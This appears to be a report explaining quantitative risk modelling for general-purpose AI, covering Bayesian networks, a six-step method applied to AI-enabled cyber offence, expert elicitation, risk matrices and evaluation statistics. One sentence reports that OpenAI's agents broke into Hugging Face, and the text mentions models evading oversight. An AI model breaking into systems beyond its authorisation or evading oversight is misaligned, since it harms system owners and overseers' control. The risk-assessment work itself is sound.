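A **Bayesian network** is a diagram of events with arrows showing which events affect the probabilities of others. Suppose half of all gangs are skilled. A skilled gang has an 80% chance of entering a computer network and, once inside, an 80% chance of wiping the backups. For an unskilled gang, both chances are 20%. An analyst who ignored skill and used the average of 50% for each step would put the chance of both at 25%. The correct figure is 34% (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.04), because most gangs that manage the first step are skilled and will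 probably manage the second. The analyst can also reason backwards from a break-in, which raises the probability that the gang is skilled from 50% to 80%.

The arrows in a Bayesian network are themselves assumptions, and they are hard to test. They cannot form a loop, so a standard network cannot represent attackers and defenders reacting to each other. The network also needs many probabilities. For example, an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024, one for each combination of causes.

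For AI, it is often unclear where the probabilities would come from. The catastrophes analysts worry about most have no track record. Even for ordinary cybercrime, Jackson and colleagues expect figures for attacks without AI to become harder to find as criminals come to use AI routinely, which would leave analysts without a baseline.

### The case for joining scenarios and numbers

Touzet and colleagues find that most work on AI consists of either writing scenarios or measuring capabilities, but not both. They argue that the two must be combined.

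They make a strong case against using numbers without scenarios. Without a causal account, analysts tend to measure whatever is easy to test. A probability for one step also means little until the analyst knows which other steps have to succeed first, as the example of the skilled gangs shows.

One argument for quantitative estimates is that scenarios without them cannot support decisions that involve trade-offs. A company might describe two scenarios as "plausible and severe" when the expected damage is 30 million euros a year in one and 300,000 in the other. If it had money for only one safeguard, those descriptions would give it no basis for choosing. Numbers also allow comparison with other industries. In aviation, the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. Numerical predictions are also easier to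 check later. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and nothing of the kind happens, someone has to explain why. A prediction of a "significant" rise is harder to test because the word can mean almost anything.

This half of the argument applies less widely. A company can find a missing safeguard by drawing a fault tree without numbers. Touzet and colleagues also warn that people give too much weight to figures, especially precise ones, and they accept that words or rough scores suit some risks better.

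Risk management in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations combines probabilities with fixed guarantees against certain unacceptable events. Such guarantees are hard to give for current AI models because nobody can trace in enough detail how the models produce their outputs.

### A method in six steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a method that joins the two halves:

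1. Choose the scenarios. The analysts list types of attacker, target and attack, and combine them. In cyber offence this gives 560 combinations. They keep those that are realistic, that represent what such attackers have done in the past, and in which AI is likely to make a difference.
2. Break each scenario into parameters. For misuse, these are the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The analysts split the chance of success into steps until an expert can estimate each one.
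3. Estimate a baseline, which is the risk with little or no use of AI. This draws on historical rates, case studies and expert review.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do. In practice these are benchmarks.
5. Tie the indicators to the parameters. For a benchmark task, specialists say what value a parameter would take if attackers had an AI model that could solve this task but nothing harder. Repeating the question for about five tasks of rising difficulty gives a curve.
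6. Combine the estimates. The analysts fit a probability distribution to each one and run a simulation to get a distribution of yearly damage.

The amount of detail in step 2 is a trade-off. Finer steps are easier to match to a benchmark and show where a safeguard would help most. But with a broader step, such as a state agency breaking into a network, an expert can draw on everything such agencies have done, while an analyst who lists three specific ways in will leave out any others.

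For step 3, the team tested whether expert review catches errors. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a risk model before sending it to a cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only one expert and one risk model.

In step 4, Murray and colleagues choose benchmarks because they are cheap and work for any AI model. Red-teaming (attempts by specialists to provoke harmful behaviour) and uplift studies are more informative, but they cost more, apply to only one AI model and soon go out of date. A suitable benchmark must be relevant to the parameter, respected by researchers, and hard enough that the best AI models score well below the maximum. Its tasks must also have a clear order of difficulty, since the method assumes that an AI model able to solve a hard task can solve all the easier ones.

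Once the curve exists, analysts can use it to estimate the risk whenever an AI model gets a new score, without consulting the specialists again. The group had earlier tried this for a single step of a cyber-attack in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), which presents reliance on experts as something to reduce as better evaluations become available. The curve is only as reliable as the link between benchmark tasks and real attacks, which the section on external validity discusses.

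For step 6, the team uses a beta distribution for probabilities, which keeps them between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of attempts, it uses a related distribution called PERT, which has a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m*, a highest value *b* and a mean of (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6. If these values are 1, 3 and 8 attempts a year, the mean is 3.5. The team then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws one value for every parameter, calculates the yearly damage, and repeats this many times. Each run takes all its values from the same expert, so that disagreement between experts shows up in the spread of the results.

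Murray and colleagues designed the method with all four specified risks in mind but have tested it in depth only on cyber offence. They make no claim about how well it works for bias or labour market disruption. They note that the baseline step works differently for loss of control, because that risk does not exist without AI.

### A worked example

These figures are again invented. Without AI, 100 attackers each make 2 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs 1 million euros. The expected damage is 100 × 2 × 0.05 × 1 million, or 10 million euros a year. With AI, each attacker makes 3 attempts a year and 8% of the attempts succeed, so the expected damage rises to 24 million euros a year.

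The damage rises by a factor of 2.4, the product of 1.5 for the extra attempts and 1.6 for the higher success rate. To estimate how much each contributes, analysts can compare the logarithms of these factors, because logarithms add when the factors multiply. On that measure, the extra attempts account for 46% of the rise and the higher success rate for 54%.

Suppose the analysts are 90% sure that each of the four values with AI lies between half and double its best estimate: 50 to 200 attackers, 1.5 to 6 attempts, 4% to 16% success, and 0.5 to 2 million euros per success. Multiplying the four lowest values gives 1.5 million euros, and multiplying the four highest gives 384 million. A simulation gives a narrower range because the four values are rarely all low or all high in the same run. If the values are independent and each is as likely to be double its best estimate as half of it (a lognormal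 shape), 90% of the runs fall between 6 and 96 million. The median is still 24 million, but the average is 34 million because a few very expensive runs raise it.

The assumption of independence makes a large difference. All four values might depend on how good the AI model turns out to be at hacking. If they are perfectly correlated, the 90% range becomes 1.5 to 384 million and the average rises to about 99 million, even though the best estimates stay the same.

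Ranges also make the comparison with the baseline less clear-cut. If the baseline values are equally uncertain, the baseline's 90% range is 2.5 to 40 million euros, which overlaps with the range for AI. When the two cases are drawn separately, the case with AI has the lower cost in 23% of runs. Part of this is an artefact, since the number of attackers and the cost of a successful attack are the same in both cases. Drawing those two values once per run and using them for both cases lowers the figure to 15%.

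These ranges describe uncertainty about the average damage per year. Damage in a given year can fall outside them, particularly if a rare attack costs a thousand times as much as a typical one. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total risk in such cases and recommend modelling extreme events separately.

### Results for cyber offence

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs sending phishing messages to a leading state agency carrying out espionage. Between these are data theft, the harvesting of login details by phishing, attacks that overload a service, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites. The paper describes the steps of each attack using MITRE ATT&CK, a public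 catalogue that groups what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access.

The team used two benchmarks of 40 tasks each as indicators. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench consists of real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The team compared the baseline with AI as of October 2025 and with a hypothetical AI model that solves every task. For October 2025, the best results it used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The team assumed that attackers can fully use the AI model's dangerous capabilities, so the results correspond to a test with safeguards off.

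Nine human specialists made estimates for one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies. To cover all nine scenarios, the team prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different cybersecurity experts. A human expert then checked the model's estimates for implausible figures.

Risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios with the AI of 2025, and the rise was largest for phishing. Risk was significantly higher again with the hypothetical AI model. None of the four parameters explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. The results were mixed on whether AI lets attackers move on to bigger targets. More attackers went after large infrastructure sites, but there was little sign of a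 shift to bigger targets in ransomware.

Risk fell in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. This was partly because the language model predicted that current AI tools would slow attackers down or mislead them. The model also often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which alone can lower an average. In an invented example, the baseline damage from an attack is most likely 1 million euros but could lie anywhere between 0.5 and 10 million, which gives a PERT mean of 2.4 million. If the estimate with AI has the same most likely value but a range of 0.5 to 2 million, the mean drops to 1.1 million.

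In the ransomware scenario, the language model's estimates can be compared with those of human specialists. Their probabilities were close, differing by 6% on average, but the language model's figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The specialists therefore expected a much larger rise in total risk, in places by more than a factor of ten. If the same gap exists in the other eight scenarios, the study understates the rise in risk that specialists would expect. Uncertainty grew with the AI model's capability in nearly every scenario.

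The phishing result needs particular caution because, as Murray and colleagues point out, neither benchmark tests social engineering (manipulating people into giving access). The largest rise therefore occurs where the indicators are least relevant. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and the AI they call "current" is now more than a year old. The study does show that a small team can apply the method all the way from benchmark scores to an estimate of yearly damage, and that someone who disagrees with the estimate can trace the disagreement to a specific parameter.

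### Unsolved problems

After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues reported in September 2026 that there is no consensus on what counts as the state-of-the-art risk modelling that the Code requires. Several of them also worked on the six-step method, so their list of problems is partly a criticism of their own work.

Experts have not agreed on which technique fits which risk. Besides the six-step method, Jackson and colleagues discuss a proposal to use a single Bayesian network, which includes defences, to judge whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a risk threshold. Results from methods with such different structures are hard to compare. A shared vocabulary would help, but only cybersecurity has one, called ATT&CK. Chemical and biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control have no equivalent.

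The problem in the worked example was dependence between parameters. Most current risk models treat all parameters as independent, even though an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Five parameters form 10 pairs and ten form 45, so modelling every link adds many new unknowns, which may be as uncertain as the thing they correct. This is one reason to keep risk models small. Another is that data is sparse, and a very detailed risk model built on weak evidence can look more accurate than it is.

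Most risk models are also static. They describe one attack against one set of defences, but both attacks and defences change within days. Analysts can include how attackers and defenders react to each other, which adds parameters, or replace the risk model often. The workshop's participants generally thought that new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable AI model, should trigger an update, and that a fixed schedule was not enough. The Code's rules for updating a Model Report are similar. The participants also recommended recording the evidence for each assumption, so that people can see which assumptions a new development has undermined.

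Validating a risk model is harder still. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but a risk model for an AI catastrophe is supposed to help prevent the only event that could confirm it. Analysts can check individual steps against uplift studies. They can also test whether the conclusions hold under reasonable changes to the inputs, but conclusions that hold may still be false. Murray and colleagues offer a more direct test in their account of the method. One of their risk models predicts that ransomware groups will carry out many more attacks that both lock and steal data once AI models can solve all of BountyBench. They expect the rise to be large enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice, although it would be hard to prove that AI caused it.

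Other open questions are who should review risk models and how much of them to publish. Participants wanted independent evaluators to check the risk models that providers build, and thought that no organisation should audit a company it also sells services to. They favoured publishing the general findings but restricting the details, because a thorough account of how to attack hospitals, for example, could help attackers.

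### Scenarios that nobody listed

Nine scenarios cover only a small part of cyber offence, let alone everything an AI model might do. If most of the danger lies in scenarios nobody has thought of, a total for the listed ones may seem meaningless. Murray and colleagues concede part of this. Analysts normally add a "leak" term to a Bayesian network to allow for causes outside the diagram, but the team set it to zero for simplicity. They also say that their scenarios do not add up to a figure for total risk.

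Jackson and colleagues suggest reading such totals as lower bounds. A lower bound can justify stopping a release more easily than allowing one. Suppose a regulator will tolerate 20 million euros of expected damage a year. If the listed scenarios add up to 24 million, the risk is too high whatever is missing. If they add up to 10 million, the regulator still does not know whether the full figure is below 20 million. Stopping a release on this basis still assumes that the estimates for the listed scenarios are not too high and that no damage is counted twice.

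Many decisions do not require an estimate of total damage. Two risk models may give very different estimates of yearly damage and still both show that one safeguard prevents more of it than another. Jackson and colleagues consider such agreement useful in itself. But a missing scenario can change a ranking too. If safeguard A prevents 6 million euros of the listed damage and safeguard B prevents 4 million, A looks better until someone finds an unlisted scenario in which B prevents another 5 million.

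They also recommend running several risk models with different assumptions and comparing the results, as weather forecasters do. Agreement between the results should raise confidence in them, and differences show which assumptions matter. The comparison helps more with doubtful assumptions than with missing scenarios, because teams that draw on the same history are likely to overlook the same scenarios.

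Murray and colleagues also reply that entirely new kinds of attack probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. One of their examples of a new kind was an attack carried out by an AI agent. Seven months later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. This suggests that a list based on past attacks can go out of date within a year, though a single incident does not show that new kinds of attack account for much of the damage.

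A provider could deal with the gap more openly by putting a figure on the leak term and including it in the safety margin that the Code requires. In the regulator's example, an allowance of 50% for unlisted scenarios would raise the 10 million euros to 15 million, still below the limit of 20 million, while an allowance of 150% would raise it to 25 million, above the limit. There is little evidence for choosing between the two allowances, but the AI Office could at least ask the provider to defend its choice.

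## Estimating probability and severity

The choice between an allowance of 50% and one of 150% for unlisted scenarios depends on judgement, as do most inputs to a risk model. A provider has to decide whose judgement to use, how to collect it and how to record the result.

### Words, matrices and distributions

The Code lets a provider express its estimate as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives as examples a single word ("moderate" or "critical"), a pair of words (probability "unlikely", impact "high") and a pair of ranges, one in per cent and one in euros.

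In the hospital case, the company at first estimated the yearly chance of an outage at about 14% and the damage at 100 million euros. If it reported this risk as "moderate", readers would not know whether it expected a frequent nuisance or a rare disaster, which call for different safeguards. Reporting it as "unlikely, with high impact" would distinguish the two, but readers would still have to guess what "unlikely" means unless the company gave a range, such as 10–20%.

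Even a pair of ranges treats all outages as about equally bad, although one might last two days and another a month. With a probability distribution, the company could state a 14% chance of some outage, a 3% chance of damage above 300 million euros and a 0.2% chance of damage above 2 billion. It could also show how unsure it is of each figure. But someone has to estimate all these figures, and the smallest probabilities, which matter most for a catastrophe, usually have the least evidence.

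An analyst can convert a distribution into a matrix cell, and the cell into a word, but cannot recover the distribution from the cell or the cell from the word. This matters because Measure 4.1 requires a provider to judge whether its overall systemic risk is acceptable, as well as each risk separately. Suppose a provider has ten independent risks, each with a 4% chance of causing serious harm in a given year, and rates each one "low". The chance that at least one causes serious harm that year is about 34%, but an analyst could not calculate this from the ten "low" ratings alone.

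### How a matrix can reverse an order

A risk matrix might set thresholds at a probability of 10% and a loss of 100 million euros. An 11% chance of losing 101 million euros exceeds both thresholds, so it is rated "high". A 9% chance of losing 1 billion euros exceeds only the loss threshold, so it is rated "medium". But the expected loss is about 11 million euros for the first risk and 90 million for the second, so the risk with the lower rating has about eight times the expected loss.

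Adding bands to a risk matrix reduces the problem of very different risks getting the same rating, but does not remove it. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk matrix*, from an Australian government review, has five bands for likelihood and four for impact. A catastrophe with a probability below 1% and a minor problem with a probability above 50% both rate "medium", although the agency's definition of "minor" includes "insignificant cost implications". The "unlikely" band runs from 1% to 20%, so two risks in the same cell can differ in probability by a factor of almost 20.

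In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example less than a tenth. He also showed that a matrix can do worse than chance if severe harms tend to be rare and mild ones common.

To see how, suppose that the cuts are at a probability of 50% and a loss of 500 million euros, and that in a group of risks, the probability in per cent plus the loss in tens of millions of euros always equals 75. A 40% chance of losing 350 million is below both cuts and rates "low", with an expected loss of 140 million. A 60% chance of losing 150 million rates "medium", with an expected loss of 90 million. Every risk in the group that rates "medium" has an expected loss below 125 million, and every risk that rates "low" has one of 125 million or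 more, so ranking them at random would be more accurate.

Cox also proved limits on how anyone can assign ratings in a risk matrix. Even if we require only that every risk with the top rating be larger than every risk with the bottom rating, the top rating cannot appear in the lowest band of probability, because that band extends down to zero and so includes risks that are practically nil. This is a problem for AI because the harms that worry people most are often improbable and enormous. An analyst can split the lowest band into finer ones, but the same limit applies to the new lowest band.

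Risk matrices are defensible as tools for discussion and triage. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* calls the matrix a coarse tool that can show large differences in risk but not fine detail. Adjacent bands on a numerical scale typically differ by a factor of ten, so the risk within one cell can vary by a factor of 100. For example, a cell for probabilities of 1–10% and losses of 10–100 million euros covers expected losses from 100,000 to 10 million euros.

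The first cell ends at 10 million euros, so it overlaps with the next cell up on either scale, which covers 1 million to 100 million. The range two steps up starts at 10 million, where the first cell ends. A matrix of this kind can therefore put two risks in the wrong order if they are one step apart, but not if they are two or more steps apart, provided that its ratings follow the number of steps.

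A risk matrix is good enough for a first sorting. Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF CRR Matrix* (2025), from an emergency-planning partnership in an English county, places about fifty risks on one page, in likelihood bands from below 0.2% to above 25%. A group that has to pick five of them for closer study can use such a page, and people without statistical training can object if a risk seems out of place. A matrix is less suited to deciding whether to release an AI model, because that decision often depends on whether a risk is just above or just below a limit, and a matrix is least reliable near the boundaries between its categories.

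### Expert elicitation step by step

For new kinds of harm, analysts get most of their estimates from expert elicitation, a structured way to get probability judgements from specialists. The 2025 pilot study *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* shows that much can go wrong even in a small exercise.

The team invited twenty people who knew both cybersecurity and AI, from think tanks, universities, research laboratories and governments. Eleven accepted, and seven answered every question. The team split the participants into two groups because groups of more than five tend not to make full use of everyone's opinion. It put colleagues from the same organisation in different groups.

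**Asking precise questions.** A usable question specifies who acts, what counts as success and what the expert should assume. "Will AI help ransomware gangs?" is too vague to be useful, because two experts can give the same answer and mean different things. In the pilot, experts estimated the probability that a gang succeeds in creating malicious software with an AI model, if the hardest task the model can solve is a particular hacking puzzle. They had to assume that the gang could use the model's full capabilities and had completed the earlier steps of the attack. Two experts still misread the question, and the team discarded their answers.

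Experts write down their estimates before hearing anyone else's, so that the first or most senior speaker does not pull the group towards one figure. Murray and colleagues ask each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those values. Analysts can then convert the ranges to the same confidence level. For example, suppose an expert's best guess is 4% and she is 60% sure that the truth lies between 2% and 10%. A common rule multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 90/60, which gives a rough 90% range of 1% to 13%.

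When experts discuss the reasons for their estimates, they may find that they differ because one imagined a gang with a week to spare and the other a gang with a year. Murray and colleagues also bring in superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, to question the experts' reasoning.

**Revising.** The experts then give second estimates, again individually. Each expert is free to keep the first one.

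How analysts combine experts' estimates can affect the result as much as the estimates themselves. Suppose five experts put a gang's yearly chance of a working exploit in the hospital case at 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 30%. The median is 3%, which gives the 14% yearly chance of an outage that the company reported. The mean is 8.2%, which gives 34%. The difference comes almost entirely from the fifth expert, who may have misunderstood the question or may be the only one who has seen what these gangs can do. Analysts should find out which before they choose a formula, and they should choose it before they see the result it gives.

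### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer questionnaires anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again over several rounds. In an early experiment on bombing requirements, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published in 1963, the highest of seven estimates was at first 100 times the lowest. By the end, after some corrections by the researchers, it was about twice the lowest. The narrower range did not show that the estimates had become more accurate.

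The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which both the pilot and Murray and colleagues used, is a modified form of Delphi. Experts give private estimates in two rounds. Between the rounds, they talk to each other to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, but nobody asks them to agree. The analysts then combine the final estimates by calculation, even if they still differ.

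The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do better on test questions whose answers the analysts know but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. An expert is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. The three values create four intervals, and over 20 questions, the true answers should fall into these intervals about 1, 9, 9 and 1 times if the expert is perfectly calibrated.

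Cooke's calibration score is, roughly, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance as the expert being scored. An expert with 1, 9, 9 and 1 scores 1. One with 2, 8, 7 and 3 scores about 0.27. A very overconfident expert, with 6, 4, 4 and 6, scores about 0.0000014. The analysts multiply this by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, so that nobody can score well just by giving very wide ones. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight.

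| | Delphi | IDEA | Cooke's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange between experts | anonymous, in writing | discussion between two private rounds | not required |
| Final figure | usually the median of the last round | usually an unweighted average | average weighted by test results |
| Main weakness | experts may converge because they want to conform | poor estimators usually count as much as good ones | needs test questions that resemble the real one |

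Tests by Cooke and others have mostly found that weighting experts by performance beats simple averaging. For AI risk, the obstacle is finding suitable test questions. An expert who knows how many ransomware attacks occurred last year may still be poor at judging what a new AI model adds, and for loss of control there are hardly any known answers to test against. Murray and colleagues give every expert equal weight. For cyber offence at least, they could have tried weighting by performance, for example by asking the panel to predict the results of uplift studies that were finished but not yet published.

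### Estimates of AI risk

The pilot covered one step of an attack on a large company. Its experts saw five puzzles from Cybench, the hacking benchmark, and had 15 minutes for each. The fastest human team took 7 minutes to solve the easiest puzzle and five and a half hours to solve the hardest. The researchers told the experts that a gang without AI had a 25% chance of success, a figure from professional forecasters in another study. The experts' estimates rose to 30–35% for a gang using the AI models of the time, and to 40–65% for a gang using a model that could solve the whole benchmark.

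The experts disagreed widely. The top of that last range implies 40 percentage points of help from AI, and the bottom implies 15. Giving everyone the same starting figure may have held the estimates close to 25%, since people tend to adjust too little from a number they have just seen. The pilot had no outcomes to compare with the estimates.

In the later cyber study by Murray and colleagues, the nine human specialists gave two rounds of estimates for the ransomware scenario. They differed greatly in how sure they were of their answers. They also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a 50% chance of success can at most double, while the number of attackers can grow a hundredfold. The spread of estimates widened for harder benchmark tasks, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable AI models.

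For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate biological risk. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model matched a top team of virologists in a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Nobody can check either figure yet, but the Institute could check the specialists' predictions of when a model would match the virologists. Most expected this to happen after 2030. Tests then showed that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already done so.

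### Language models as simulated experts

Human panels take a lot of expert time. According to Murray and colleagues, a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare combination of skills, so the group used a language model to cover all nine of its cyber scenarios.

The language model first analyses a benchmark task and works out what else an AI model that can solve it could probably do. It then sets a plausible range for the parameter, checks whether the range is too narrow or too wide, and tests its estimate against what would happen in practice. The team repeats the procedure with five invented profiles and averages the answers. One profile describes someone who leads simulated attacks on large companies and has a "hands-on understanding of what works in real environments".

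In the team's checks, the simulated experts could tell hard Cybench puzzles from easy ones, gave higher estimates for more capable AI models, and responded sensibly when the attacker became more skilled or the defences stronger. Swapping one hacking benchmark for the other changed their estimates by at most 3.6 percentage points. These results show that the estimates are consistent, but consistent estimates can still be badly wrong. The simulated experts closely matched only one of the two groups of human experts they were compared with.

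In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts gave lower estimates than the human specialists, and the gap grew with the difficulty of the task. The simulated experts' written reasons help explain the gap, as they show more doubt that an AI model which excels at competition puzzles would be much use in a real attack. That doubt may be justified, so the gap alone does not prove that the language model simulating the experts was the worse judge. But the simulated experts were also less uncertain than the human specialists, especially about very capable AI models, where there is least evidence.

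The opinions of five profiles of one language model are also not independent. If the errors of five experts have a correlation of 0.3, their average is about as informative as that of 2.3 independent experts. At a correlation of 0.8, which seems plausible for a single language model in five roles, the equivalent is only 1.2 experts, and using fifty profiles would barely increase it. Combining language models from different developers might help more, although they are trained on much of the same text.

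These methods still need to be checked against external evidence. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong. They propose publishing predictions of uplift studies' results before the studies begin, which seems the best test available.

### The forecasters' record

Forecasts about AI that could be checked have often been too cautious. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants predicted progress on several AI benchmarks. On average, superforecasters gave the results that occurred a probability of about 10%, and AI specialists about 25%. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Institute also reported that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its current panel is substantially underestimating progress.

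This is evidence about how fast AI models improve. It does not show that experts underestimate harm, since criminals may be slow to use a capability that arrives early. Estimates conditional on a capability, like those in the pilot, avoid part of the problem because experts do not have to predict when an AI model will have that capability.

The forecasting record is more directly relevant to the provider's duty to estimate when a future model will reach the next risk tier. The provider may give a range or distribution and draw on surveys and aggregate forecasts, but it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. A provider that relies on a survey with a median estimate of 2029 should therefore check how late the dates predicted in similar surveys have been.

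### The dispute over numbers

Critics of quantification say that a figure such as "14%" looks like a measurement when much of it is guesswork. Murray and colleagues attach a warning to their cyber figures, but people can easily quote the figures without it.

The probability of a rare catastrophe is even harder to estimate. If one expert puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.1% and another at 1%, a century without a disaster has a probability of 90% under the first estimate and 37% under the second. A hundred years without a disaster would therefore favour the first estimate only by a factor of about 2.5, and no regulator can wait that long. Severity is no easier to estimate, and the expected loss depends heavily on it. A 1% chance of losing 1 billion euros is an expected loss of 10 million, but if the loss might really be 100 billion, the expected loss rises to 1 billion.

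Describing a risk in words instead of numbers hides the guess about its probability. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to describe a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers, which he recorded in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), ranged from 20% to 80%. The analysts had agreed on a phrase without noticing that they disagreed about the probability. Similarly, a company that calls a risk "moderate" and releases its model has accepted some probability of harm, but outsiders cannot tell how high it is.

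Describing risks in words also makes it harder to set priorities, as with the two "plausible and severe" scenarios in the previous section. Jackson and colleagues find that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative and expresses uncertainty through narrative or a set of scenarios.

Critics are right to object to single figures, especially for catastrophes, but their objection is a reason to publish ranges and the reasoning behind them. Jackson and colleagues describe an approach by Wisakanto and colleagues that uses broad bands and requires assessors to document their assumptions and uncertainty. For very rare harms, a band such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 a year" may be the narrowest that anyone can defend, but it still rules out more than the word "low" does.

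A range can also show when an estimate is too weak to support a decision. In the hospital case, suppose the experts can say only that a gang's yearly chance of a working exploit is between 2% and 6%. The yearly chance of an outage is then between about 10% and 26%. If the company's limit is 30%, the uncertainty does not affect the decision. If the limit is 20%, the company cannot claim to have met it. It should gather better evidence on the chance of a working exploit or strengthen the safeguards until the whole range is below the limit.

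## Internal validity: whether a result is right for the test that was run

In the hospital case, the company's evidence that its model can write exploits comes from one test, in which the model exploited flaws in 15 of 50 tasks. The first question is whether 30% is the right score for this test, which is narrower than the question of what 30% means for real hospitals.

The Code's glossary, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, calls this internal validity. Results have it if they are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and free from methodological shortcomings that could undermine them. The glossary lists signs of it:

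- large enough samples, with measured statistical significance and power;
- controls for confounding variables;
- no test data in the model's training;
- repeated runs under varied conditions;
- detailed inspection of what the model did;
- protection against biased labelling.

The Code also mentions disclosing the test settings and reducing the model's ability to evade oversight. It gives these as examples and accepts that the evidence will differ between risks and methods.

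### Chance and sample size

An AI model's output is partly random, so the same model can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack on it has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 6 of 10 for a later version of the same model.

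A 95% confidence interval shows which true success rates fit such a result reasonably well. If people repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. For small samples, statisticians often use Wilson's formula, where *p* is the observed success rate, *n* the number of runs and *z* is 1.96:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

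For 3 of 10 runs, the interval is (0.3 + 0.192 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 of 10, it is about 31% to 83%. Two intervals can overlap a little even when a difference is real, so testing the difference directly is better. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, two equally capable versions would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if that figure is below 5%.

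The 20 runs alone are therefore not enough to establish an improvement, but other evidence makes one likely. The later version completed a second simulated network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 runs, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes the later version as much stronger.

Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a real difference. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, ten runs of each version would give a significant result only about one time in eight. By the standard formula, raising that chance to 80% takes about 42 runs of each version. If the true rates were 30% and 40%, reaching 80% would take about 356 runs of each.

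Low statistical power can favour a provider that claims the "similarly safe or safer" exemption, because a small test could easily show no significant difference between the provider's new model and a much weaker reference model. The Code does require providers to leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error in this comparison.

Testers can also get more information from each run. An attack that stops at step 30 gets the same pass-or-fail score as one that stops at step 3, so AISI also counts the steps completed. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

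Wilson's formula gives a range of 19% to 44% for the hospital company's 15 successes in 50 tasks. The company set its risk tier at 40%, which is within that range. Even if its testers had drawn out everything the model could do, the sample would be too small to show that the model is below the tier.

### Related tasks and shared tasks

That range assumes 50 unrelated tasks. Suppose the tasks come from ten programs with five flaws each, and that a model which can exploit one flaw in a program can usually exploit the others. Statisticians correct for this correlation by dividing the number of tasks by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of tasks per group and *r* is the correlation within a group. With five tasks per group and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 3, so the 50 tasks give about as much information as 17 independent ones. The simple margin of error grows from about 13 percentage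 points to about 22.

Repeated runs of one task are related in the same way. AISI's estimates of the longest cyber tasks that models can complete rely on only six tasks of eight hours or more. Running each of them ten times would give 60 results but still only six tasks. AISI therefore calculates its ranges by resampling both tasks and runs. It draws a random set of tasks, allowing repeats, then draws runs within each task and recalculates the estimate. It does this 1,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the estimates as the range.

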